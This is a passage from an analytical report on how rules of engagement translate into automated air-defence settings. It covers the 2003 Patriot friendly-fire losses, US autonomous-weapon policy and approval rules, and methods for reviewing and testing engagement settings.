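|---|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Covered the many types available worldwide and were "very broad"; should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat | No specific finding |
| ROE for such missiles | Not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a misclassified friendly aircraft | Confirms that Patriot had a self-defence role against them, with no finding on the wording |
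| IFF | The battery could query in encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes; the Tornado's IFF had a fault | Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises |
| Links | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour | Batteries could be "very much alone", some with weak links even to their battalion |
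| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system; they practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms | Crews learned to trust the software, and the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war |

The row on ROE matters most for translating rules into settings. According to the task force, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so the crew could not have fired at the track as an ordinary aircraft under an air-defence mission. The label "anti-radiation missile" brought it under the self-defence rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and ROE. As with the Aegis identification statements, the criteria for the label had in effect become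 part of the ROE, so a crew could obey the rules and still kill two allies. Central Command's finding is therefore compatible with the RAF board's criticism of the ROE.

The board treated the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor because their absence made the accident more likely. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, so it offered a second chance of recognition if Mode 4 failed. However, Mode 1 might not have saved this aircraft. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not respond, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. Having the right codes in the battery would have helped only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone.

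The Tornado's crew could not compensate for the fault either. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew didn't know their IFF had failed. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning.

The return route also contributed, because the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for Ali Al Salem and its flight profile met the missile criteria as it began to descend. The people who wrote the procedures had not considered the Patriot batteries' positions or the likely arcs of their missiles. Before the war, an engineer could have run that return profile through the classification criteria with the IFF reply set to "none". If the simulated aircraft had been classified as a missile, planners could have moved the route, changed the criteria or warned the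 batteries.

Delay might also have saved the aircraft. The board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A designer could require a track to match the criteria for, say, 15 seconds before it is classified as a missile. A real missile at 900 metres a second would fly 13.5 kilometres in that time. There is time for this wait if the radar detects the missile a minute away, but not if it detects it 20 seconds away.

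### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado loss, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried Central Command's statement that the F-16's missile had damaged the radar and that no Americans had been hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, dates the incident a day later and reports that the pilot destroyed the battery, but the command's statement is the better source for both details because it came out within a day of the event.

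The Defense Science Board found that the F-16's crew had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. It is unclear from public accounts how much the aircraft's own stored radar data contributed. *Machine Failing* notes that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. The F-16's weapon was an AGM-88, an American anti-radiation missile. Even if a Patriot crew had classified it correctly, criteria that covered only Iraqi types might have missed it.

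On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that more than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq each day and that pilots had to follow "airborne highways". In his last e-mail home, White had said Patriot missiles were one of his main concerns.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a detailed account of what went wrong. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the Tornado loss, he writes, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before each launch. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare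 for an engagement and ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In automatic mode, the system then needed no further order:

launch = automatic mode and launcher ready and qualifying track.

Standby had kept the second condition false until the director's order made it true, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The newer type of Patriot interceptor uses its own seeker as it nears the target. This interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

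Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They also found violations of standard launch procedures, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the released summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley, by contrast, says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

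Interference between radars may explain part of the difference. *Machine Failing* reports that when nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The F/A-18 could therefore have helped create the false track without flying like a ballistic missile. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented this loss, because the false track was of a ballistic missile. Planners would have had to consider how close together the radars stood and how they shared the airspace, which also vary by theatre.

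### Were the criteria too wide for Iraq?

The RAF board thought so, and it had more evidence than anyone who has written publicly about the Tornado since. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, repeated the finding to Parliament, which is not independent support. The list of Iraqi launches that Central Command gave to Arms Control Today in April 2003 also supports the board's view. It contained Ababil-100 and al Samoud missiles, FROG rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. However, planners did not have this list before the war, and an enemy may own weapons it never fires.

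*Machine Failing* cites Scharre's finding that operational testing had already identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. The paper itself argues that earlier feedback from operators could have shown designers that they needed algorithms that adapt to the local missile threat.

Nobody outside the programme can check how much tighter the criteria could have been, because the values are secret. An Iraqi missile's flight profile might have overlapped with a descending Tornado's. But an invented example can illustrate the trade-off in tightening the criteria. In one month, a battery tracks 10,000 friendly or civil aircraft and 10 missiles.

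| Criterion | Missiles selected | Other tracks selected | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: catches 99% of missiles and 0.1% of the rest | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Narrow: catches 95% of missiles and 0.001% of the rest | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Half of the tracks that the wide criterion selects are friendly or civil, while about 99 percent of those that the narrow criterion selects are missiles.

As the last column shows, the narrow criterion makes the battery miss one missile every two months on average, instead of one every ten. Each month, it removes 9.9 false selections and adds 0.4 missed missiles, a ratio of about 25 to 1. If every false selection led to the loss of an aircraft and every missed missile hit something, the narrow criterion would be the better choice unless a missile hit was more than about 25 times as bad as losing an aircraft. A commander might well consider it that bad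 if the missile had a chemical warhead and was aimed at a crowded camp. In practice, crews can stop some false engagements and engage some missed missiles by hand, so the actual number of aircraft saved per additional missile hit also depends on the crew.

Now suppose that the criteria stay the same but the battery faces 1,000 missiles and only 100 other tracks. On average, the wide criterion misses 10 missiles and selects 0.1 other tracks, while the narrow one misses 50 missiles and selects 0.001 other tracks. Almost any commander would choose the wide one, because the narrow one lets 40 more missiles through to spare about a tenth of an aircraft.

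Patriot's automatic mode came from a setting much like this second one. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. In 2003 coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board puts at 4,000 to 1. Its task force also estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

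The missile criteria were one of several protections. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the IFF check fails on 1 percent of the 41,000 flights and that 2 percent of flights match the missile profile at some point. If the two are independent, about 8 flights will meet both conditions. Cutting either rate by a factor of ten reduces that to about 0.8, and cutting both reduces it to about 0.08. A planner could therefore get the same benefit from better transponders as from tighter criteria. The percentage of flights that match the profile also depends on their routes. If the approved descent into an air base resembles a missile's path, every aircraft that returns there will match, and only IFF or a human will protect it.

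The RAF board's criticism of the criteria is persuasive for the Tornado, since the battery was looking for a worldwide range of missiles in airspace full of coalition aircraft. Tighter values could have let through a missile that intelligence had missed. The broad criteria could still have alerted the crew, as in the repaired Aegis statement, while only tracks that matched the known Iraqi types received the self-defence label.

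### What changed afterwards

The first changes came during the war and restricted units' authority to fire rather than changing the engagement criteria. The standby order after the Tornado loss was one of them. After the F/A-18 loss, Hawley writes, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the engagement. Such an order takes effect at once and needs no new software. But the approval requirement left too little time for many ballistic missile engagements, and Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no losses. Similar limits were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

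Britain concentrated on what it controlled. The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations included research into the Tornado's IFF failures and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The board also wanted British liaison officers to follow up on American action. None of the published recommendations proposed changing Patriot's missile criteria, although the board had called those criteria too broad.

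The Defense Science Board task force recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing a better air picture and giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. According to *Machine Failing*, the Army upgraded the software and adjusted the operators' interfaces, but neither inquiry's public summary includes new values for classifying anti-radiation missiles.

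Training changed in content more than in length. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, recounts that the Army Research Laboratory began a review in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery, who was concerned about "unwarranted trust in automation". Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classification of a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, that crews still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

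### Identification between partners

Coalition partners have to recognise one another's aircraft whether a computer or a person makes the decision to fire. In March 2026, during a war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also treats the loss as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

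Press reports attribute the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If they are right, the pilot misidentified the F-15Es, and the settings of a ground-based missile system played no direct part. Unless a published inquiry finds otherwise, the incident is evidence of a failure to identify an ally, not of badly chosen engagement criteria. Commanders would still need to establish which IFF codes the two air forces shared, whether the Kuwaiti pilot could see the American positions, and who was responsible for warning each air force about the other's flights.

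## Who writes, reviews and approves the settings

Two groups of people control the settings of an American air-defence system. The chain of command decides when forces may fire. Programme offices, contractors, testers and tactics centres decide what the system can do and advise crews on how to use it. Public documents describe the chain of command fairly well but seldom identify who chose the value of a particular setting.

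### The chain of command

Orders go from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, most of whom run operations in a region such as the Middle East. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues the standing rules and joint doctrine, but he commands no forces, so he can't order a ship to change a setting on his own authority.

A combatant commander can request supplemental measures and impose restrictions. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, also requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways that fit their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval, whatever the ROE permit. The ROE might therefore allow a ship to engage a certain kind of target even though its weapon system isn't approved to do so automatically.

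Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine on air and missile threats, a joint force commander normally appoints an area air defence commander, often the air component commander. The area air defence commander writes the air defence plan, which covers identification, weapons control and who may order an engagement. Much of the translation from ROE to settings starts with this plan. The area air defence commander can delegate engagement authority to regional commanders and take it back.

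Captains and battery commanders work within that plan. An Aegis captain decides which weapons doctrine to activate. A Patriot battery commander usually has less freedom, because the battalion directs engagements. In 2003, for example, a battalion's order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18.

| Level | May write or order | May not do | What public sources do not show |
|---|---|---|---|
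| President and Secretary of Defense | ROE for an operation, including measures that only the Secretary can approve | Permit what the law forbids | Whether they ever see engagement criteria |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Standing ROE and joint doctrine | Command forces independently | Whether the secret enclosures mention automation modes |
| Combatant commander | Measures and restrictions for the region | Use a system outside its approval | Whether the staff compares stored criteria with the ROE |
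| Area air defence commander | Air defence plan, identification rules, weapons control status | Loosen ROE from above | Whether the plan sets numerical thresholds for each system |
| Captain or battery commander | Local settings and stricter limits | Exceed the plan or the ROE, except as self-defence allows | Which thresholds the crew can see |

The self-defence exception has caused difficulty in practice. In 2003 the Air Force ordered Patriot units to get specific approval before firing, even in self-defence, and it is unclear how lawyers reconciled this order with the exception.

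The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves the ROE for a NATO operation, and alliance commanders pass them down. Governments can add restrictions for their own forces, and each remains responsible for the legality of its own weapons. So a British frigate and an American cruiser can receive the same ROE but carry settings that their governments approved separately. A NATO commander who wants the two ships to behave alike would have to compare those settings, which either government may refuse to disclose.

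### The technical line

A Navy programme office sets the requirements for Aegis and controls its configuration, and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. Raytheon builds Patriot for an Army programme office. Neither company has any authority over ROE, but a commander who needs a condition that the code can't test has to request new software and wait for it.

A contractor may also be able to change a system after delivery. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not specify which official must approve. A programme office could approve an update that changes how the system labels tracks "hostile", and the captain who relies on that label might not know.

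Contractors and government teams increasingly write code with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under it, developers remain accountable for AI-generated code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The review requirement covers code, scripts and automated tests. It is less clear whether it covers a table of thresholds, although a wrong threshold can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code.

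Test bodies supply evidence but don't normally choose settings. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the results meet the required standard. A test finding changes a setting only if someone with authority over the configuration acts on it. The Army, for example, did not act on the warning from Patriot's testers before the Tornado shootdown.

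Tactics centres, such as the US Navy's Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, develop and teach ways of fighting. They can recommend how to arrange doctrine statements, but the captain activates them. Public sources do not show whether the Navy issues standard statements, how far a captain may depart from them, or who signed the Patriot missile criteria that the RAF board called "very broad".

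### Weapons reviews and settings checks

Lawyers can examine an automated weapon when a government acquires it and again when a commander is about to use it. At the acquisition stage, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but its own policy requires similar reviews, and the Department of Defense directive applies them to the acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

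Reviewers at acquisition consider the weapon's normal or expected use. They can ask whether crews can direct it at lawful targets and whether a treaty bans it, but they can't know which airliners will cross a particular strait five years later. Whoever checks the settings before use has to consider the stored values together with the current ROE and the local traffic. Aegis could easily pass the acquisition review, and a captain could still write a statement that makes it fire on every unidentified track in a civil air corridor.

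The directive addresses part of this problem. Before fielding a system that needs senior approval, officials must verify that operators can use it in accordance with ROE that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Reviewers therefore have to guess at ROE that nobody has written yet. If the actual rules are stricter than expected, someone in the theatre has to notice the difference.

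The commander's legal adviser is the natural person to notice a mismatch between the settings and the rules. The adviser explains what the rules permit and helps to draft them, but the commander decides. These lawyers usually serve on the staffs of larger formations, not on individual destroyers. Public documents do not show whether a legal adviser must read a ship's doctrine statements before the captain activates them.

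A lawyer who reads the settings may learn little from a list of speeds and heights. An engineer can help by translating the settings back into ordinary language without looking at the ROE. A statement that covers inbound tracks below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres a second and without a valid IFF reply would become: "The ship will fire by itself on anything low and fast that approaches without a working transponder." The lawyer can see at once that "anything" includes aircraft with people aboard.

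The lawyer can then propose cases, such as a medical aircraft, a defector or an airliner making an emergency descent, for the engineer to run through the conditions. If the system would fire on the medical aircraft, they have to find out whether the fault lies in the rule, the proxy or missing data. The lawyer can't fix a poor radar measurement, and the commander, not the engineer, should decide how much risk to the medical aircraft is acceptable.

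For new weapons, the directive brings the two professions together in an Autonomous Weapon System Working Group. The group includes representatives of the Pentagon's lawyers, testers, engineers, AI office and policy staff, and of the Joint Chiefs. The directive creates no equivalent group for settings that a theatre command chooses later.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies a weapon by what it can do after activation. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. One flight of aircraft counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets doesn't.

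Aegis is autonomous in Auto-Special mode under these definitions, because an Auto-Special doctrine statement describes a class of tracks. More precisely, it is "operator-supervised", because the crew can intervene. Montgomery's view that Aegis is semi-autonomous in practice describes how crews use the firing key, but it doesn't match the official definition. Aegis is still classified as autonomous when Auto-Special is off, because the directive treats a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

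An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of senior approval. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it before formal development, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before fielding, it needs approval from the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment. Among other things, these officials verify that the system completes engagements within the time and area its commander intends, and that it stops or asks an operator if it cannot. If there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the requirement.

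Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against urgent or saturation attacks, provided that they engage only "materiel" targets;
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against materiel targets;
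- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The exemption for local defence covers Aegis firing at anti-ship missiles and Patriot protecting an air base from ballistic missiles. Other uses are less clear-cut. A crewed aircraft may not count as "materiel", because it has people inside, and the directive leaves the definition of that term to a Pentagon dictionary. A battery that defends a city may not be defending an "installation". These doubts matter because a combatant commander needs the senior officials' approval to use an exempt system outside its exemption.

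Exempt systems still need legal reviews, testing and the ordinary approvals for military purchases. Officials also have to document why a system is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the defensive systems most likely to fire automatically in a crowded sky can enter service without the highest level of review. The usual argument is that a missile attack leaves no time for anything but automatic fire and that the targets are missiles, not people. This argument depends on correct identification, and the Tornado was mistaken for a missile.

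The review process also depends on having enough staff. The directive makes the Pentagon's digital and AI office partly responsible for turning ethical principles into testable requirements. In February 2026 the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which covers a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey is weak evidence about air defence, because it covered only ten of more than 300 projects and not all of them are weapons.

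### What changed in 2026

The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart and the working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The White House then ordered another update within 90 days, and yearly reviews afterwards, in a memorandum called NSPM-11. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September.

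The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions. No new text appears to have become public by 10 November, so the 2023 directive is the latest version available to outside readers, although the Pentagon could have completed a replacement without releasing it. The White House also planned a classified annex to the memorandum.

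People who know the process mostly agreed about the order. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thinks 90 days is enough for modest changes but too short for a proper overhaul. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum. Both comments predate any new directive, so they are not evidence of what one would contain.

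The definitions could matter more than the approval procedure. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, threat-evaluation software might need its own review even if the launcher had already been reviewed. The 2023 text lets semi-autonomous weapons identify, cue and prioritise targets automatically as long as an operator keeps control over selecting them. An operator who accepted every recommendation would satisfy that wording but add very little judgement.

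Joint targeting doctrine, which covers how forces choose targets for attack, also changed in April 2026. The Pentagon has not published the new version, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of it. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes AI systems that would initiate actions while people monitor them. The reported passages do not change who holds approval authority, and a Pentagon official said that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions.

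### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

New counter-drone guidance, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, changes the approval process. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the guidance's main provisions. Officials must use relevant approvals from other services or agencies to speed up their own decisions. They can issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Lawyers should finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

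Anyone who rejects a request must give signed reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an approving official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, also requires completed legal reviews to go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

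Delay is risky if drones are flying over a base. But the published accounts don't describe a matching duty to send the task force signed reasons for an approval. A busy official may find it easier to approve a doubtful request than to defend a refusal, especially if they can call the approval interim.

Settings could also go unreviewed because of the provision on repeat safety reviews. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the Pentagon's announcement, services may not review a system's safety again if its configuration and use case are the same, except after a significant change that adds a risk. In an invented example, a desert base has approved a gun that fires on drones flying slower than 60 metres a second, and a base beside a small airport wants the same gun. Many light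 aircraft land at less than 60 metres a second, so the same setting is far more dangerous at the second base. Officials will review the gun again if they treat the airport as a new use case, but they might not if they compare only the equipment and the software version.

The guidance does not change the rules for operational use, so a commander who receives an approved gun sooner still needs authority to fire it and settings that keep it within that authority.

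### When a change of settings needs a new review

The Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the original approval no longer covers it. Thresholds and weights are not on that list, but a large change of settings can still alter the targets, for example if somebody extends an automatic statement from missiles to crewed aircraft. Moving the weapon from an empty ocean to a busy strait can alter the environment even if no setting changes.

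The argument for treating settings as part of the weapon is that a commander who changes a number can endanger a track as much as an engineer who changes the code. The argument against is that review can be too slow. An enemy can adapt in days, a 10-day legal review is useless for an IFF code that expires after 24 hours, and a crew waiting for permission may keep fighting with values it knows are wrong.

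The directive's testing provisions show how a rule could become unworkable if applied literally. They define an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may order more testing for each new state. If every combination of active doctrine statements counted as a separate state, a ship with only twelve statements would have thousands of states, so someone has to decide which changes matter.

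A reasonable criterion is whether the change lets the system fire on tracks that it would previously have left alone. If S₀ is the set of automatic engagements that reviewers approved and S₁ the set under the new settings, the tracks that need attention are those in

S₁ \ S₀,

which means everything in the new set that was not in the old one. The values in the following table are invented.

| Change | Tracks newly exposed to automatic fire | Suitable check |
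|---|---|---|
| Load the day's IFF code | None, if friendly aircraft have the same code | A second person compares the code |
| Raise the minimum speed from 200 to 250 m/s | None | An engineer checks which missiles the system would now miss |
| Lower the minimum speed from 300 to 200 m/s | Everything between those speeds that meets the other conditions | A lawyer and an engineer review it |
| Move a statement from Auto SM to Auto-Special | Every track the statement covers | The commander who controls automatic engagement approves it |
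| Add crewed aircraft to an automatic statement | Crewed aircraft that meet the conditions | Officials decide whether the original approval still applies |

Reviewers should compare each change with the last approved settings, not with yesterday's. If a crew lowers the minimum speed from 300 to 200 metres a second in five steps of 20, reviewers who examine only changes above 10 percent would miss all five, although the total reduction is 33 percent.

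Approving a range of settings in advance would avoid many urgent reviews. Officials could allow any minimum speed from 250 to 400 metres a second, and the captain could choose within that range as the threat changed. This works less well when several settings interact. A low minimum speed may be safe with a low ceiling but dangerous with a high one, so the approval has to cover the combination. It should also lapse if the ship moves to airspace that the reviewers did not consider.

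### Rules for operators or rules for weapons

Most ROE address the person who uses force. J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, a Dutch specialist in the law of military operations, has argued that autonomous weapons may require weapon-specific rules instead of operator-oriented ones. An operator-oriented rule might permit a battery to defend itself against a hostile act. A hypothetical weapon-specific rule might permit Patriot to engage ballistic missiles automatically but require battalion approval before it engages anything it classifies as an anti-radiation missile.

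The second version exposes a choice that the first leaves to engineers, which in the Tornado case was the choice of criteria for the label "anti-radiation missile". A commander who had to approve a separate rule for that label would have had a reason to ask how reliable it was. The answer might not have reached the battery in time, but someone in the chain of command would have been responsible for the risk.

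In 2024 the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, published an argument for using ROE as the framework for military AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy made a similar proposal, stressing that ROE are specific and flexible. ROE also have a practical advantage over a new treaty or agency, because armed forces already have people who draft, approve, teach and enforce them. A commander can limit the use of an AI system through the same channel used to limit the use of a gun.

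The objection to detailed rules is that they go out of date quickly and restrict commanders. Suppose the ROE themselves prohibit automatic fire on anything slower than 700 metres a second because the enemy has only fast missiles. The enemy then buys a missile that flies at 250 metres a second. If only the Secretary of Defense can amend the rule, every battery in the theatre has to engage the new missile manually until he does. Detailed rules also put more secret numbers into more documents, and a rule written for one software version may be meaningless in the next.

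This is a good argument against putting numbers in the ROE, but a weaker one against weapon-specific rules. Even under broad rules, commanders are bound by thresholds that other people chose and that they may never have seen. It would be sensible for the ROE to state whom a system may fire on and whether it may do so automatically. The area air defence commander could set the speeds, heights and distances in a classified annex for each type of system and amend them as the threat changes. The rule "Never engage aircraft automatically" would then stay the same while the commander updated the values that distinguish missiles from aircraft.

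The annex must not reverse the rule it implements. If a commander lowers the minimum speed so far that aircraft routinely meet the missile criteria, the prohibition on automatic engagement no longer works, even though its wording has not changed. Approval therefore has to cover both the rule and the values in the annex.

### The approval record

An approval record should let another officer work out what the system could do, why somebody permitted it and when that permission ends. An invented record for the repaired Aegis statement might contain the following.

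| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Never engage aircraft automatically", from the ROE of 3 May |
| Settings | The complete file, version 14, for software version 9, with a checksum |
| Plain meaning | Fires automatically only on low, fast, inbound tracks that an operator has labelled as missiles; prepares other matching tracks and waits |
| Missing data | No IFF reply leaves identity unknown and cannot create the missile label |
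| Scope | Two named cruisers in the escort area, 5 May to 4 June |
| Evidence | Test reports, including failed cases |
| Known weakness | An operator may label a friendly jet as a missile |
| People | The author, engineer, lawyer and approving commander, with the authority each one used and any objections |
| End of approval | 4 June, or earlier if the ROE, software, area or known missile threat changes |

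A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The crew can compare the checksum of the loaded settings with the one in the record. If they match, the ship has the version the commander approved, but that version may still be flawed.

If a learned model supplies an identity label, the record also needs the model's version and its training and test data. The software instruction that MeriTalk describes already requires records of models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. The approval should lapse when the model changes, because a new model can change which tracks are labelled as missiles even if every speed and height in the settings file stays the same.

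The record should include objections because the approving commander may accept a risk for good reasons that later stop applying. For example, a lawyer might object to a wide missile criterion, and the commander might still approve it for one week because intelligence officers expect an attack. The officer who inherits the settings in the second week needs to know both the objection and why the commander overruled it.

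## Testing the settings before use

The approval record for the Aegis statement has a line for test reports. The Department of Defense directive already requires tests of the weapon, but a commander also needs evidence about the settings the ship will carry. Verification checks whether the system does what its settings specify, and validation checks whether those settings express what the ROE mean.

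Let T be the set of automatic engagements that the settings describe on paper. As before, S is the set that the system carries out by itself, and R is the set that the ROE permit. Verification checks that S = T, and validation checks that T ⊆ R. A system can pass one and fail the other. The Tornado shootdown appears to have been a validation failure, because the Patriot battery followed stored criteria that were too broad. In the F/A-18 loss, the settings did not call for the false ballistic missile, and a verification test with several radars close together might have revealed that problem.

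| Method | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the settings back | No | Yes |
| Checking for conflicts, gaps and dead rules | No, unless testers use the system's own software | In part |
| Running every combination | Yes, for the logic | Yes, if a lawyer supplies the prohibitions |
| Replaying recorded traffic | Yes, from the track onwards | Yes, for ordinary traffic |
| Simulation | In part | Yes, for attacks and rare cases |
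| Running with weapons withheld | Yes, up to the launch | Yes, for local traffic |
| Live fire | Yes, including the interception | Very little |

The methods run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so testers can remove many faults before anyone pays for a ship or a missile.

### Reading the settings back

An engineer's plain-language translation can serve as a test if the lawyer and the commander each first write down what the ship should do about, say, 30 invented tracks. The engineer then runs the tracks through the conditions, and the three discuss every mismatch. This might take a day. If the lawyer and the commander disagree with each other, the rule itself needs revising.

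Plain words can give a commander the wrong idea of a setting's limits. A commander who hears "low and fast" may picture a missile, although the minimum speed in the invented Aegis statement, 200 metres a second, is below an airliner's cruising speed. The engineer should therefore name a familiar object just inside and just outside each limit. Technical terms such as "Auto SM" need the same care. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the research organisation CNA, puts shared vocabulary first among its categories of risk, because an operator who misunderstands a designer's term may misuse the system.

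A read-back cannot reveal a software fault, and if the engineer misreads a setting, the lawyer will approve the misreading.

### Conflicts, gaps and dead rules

Two active statements conflict when they assign incompatible responses to the same track. A program can find conflicts by comparing ranges. Suppose a firing statement covers heights from 0 to 100 metres and speeds above 200 metres a second, and a restriction covers a corridor from 0 to 1,000 metres at any speed. The ranges overlap in height and speed, so if the corridor also passes through the area the firing statement covers, some track can match both. Two statements cannot conflict if their ranges for even one attribute do not overlap. A computer can check every pair of a ship's statements in well under a second.

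A gap is a track that no statement covers, such as the diving missile in the Aegis example. Testers can find gaps by checking every known type of missile and aircraft against the statements and listing those that match none.

A dead rule is one that can never take effect. For example, an officer writing a rule for missiles below 100 metres might enter a minimum speed of 900, thinking of kilometres an hour, when the field takes metres a second and the value should be 250. If no missile in the threat file flies that fast at that height, the rule will never fire. A crew could sail with it for months without noticing, because a rule that cannot fire looks the same as one that has not yet been needed. A dead restriction is worse for friendly aircraft. If someone enters a corridor's floor above its ceiling, the corridor will not protect any aircraft using it.

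This check requires a settings file that a program can read and a documented order of priority among statements. It will not detect rules that are consistent but wrong.

### Every combination of conditions

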